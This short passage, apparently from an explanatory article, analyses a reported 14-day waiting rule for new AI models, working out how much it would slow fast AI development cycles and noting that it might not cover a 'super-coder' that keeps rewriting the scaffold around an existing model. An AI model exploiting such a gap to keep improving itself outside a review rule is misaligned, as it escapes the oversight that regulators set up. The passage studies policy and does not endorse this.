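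A 14-day wait would make a 90-day generation about 16% longer, but it would triple the length of a one-week generation. The rule would therefore slow the loop most when it was running fastest, whatever the new model was good at. But The Straits Times describes the rule as covering new models, so it might not slow a super-coder that kept rewriting the scaffold around a model already in use.
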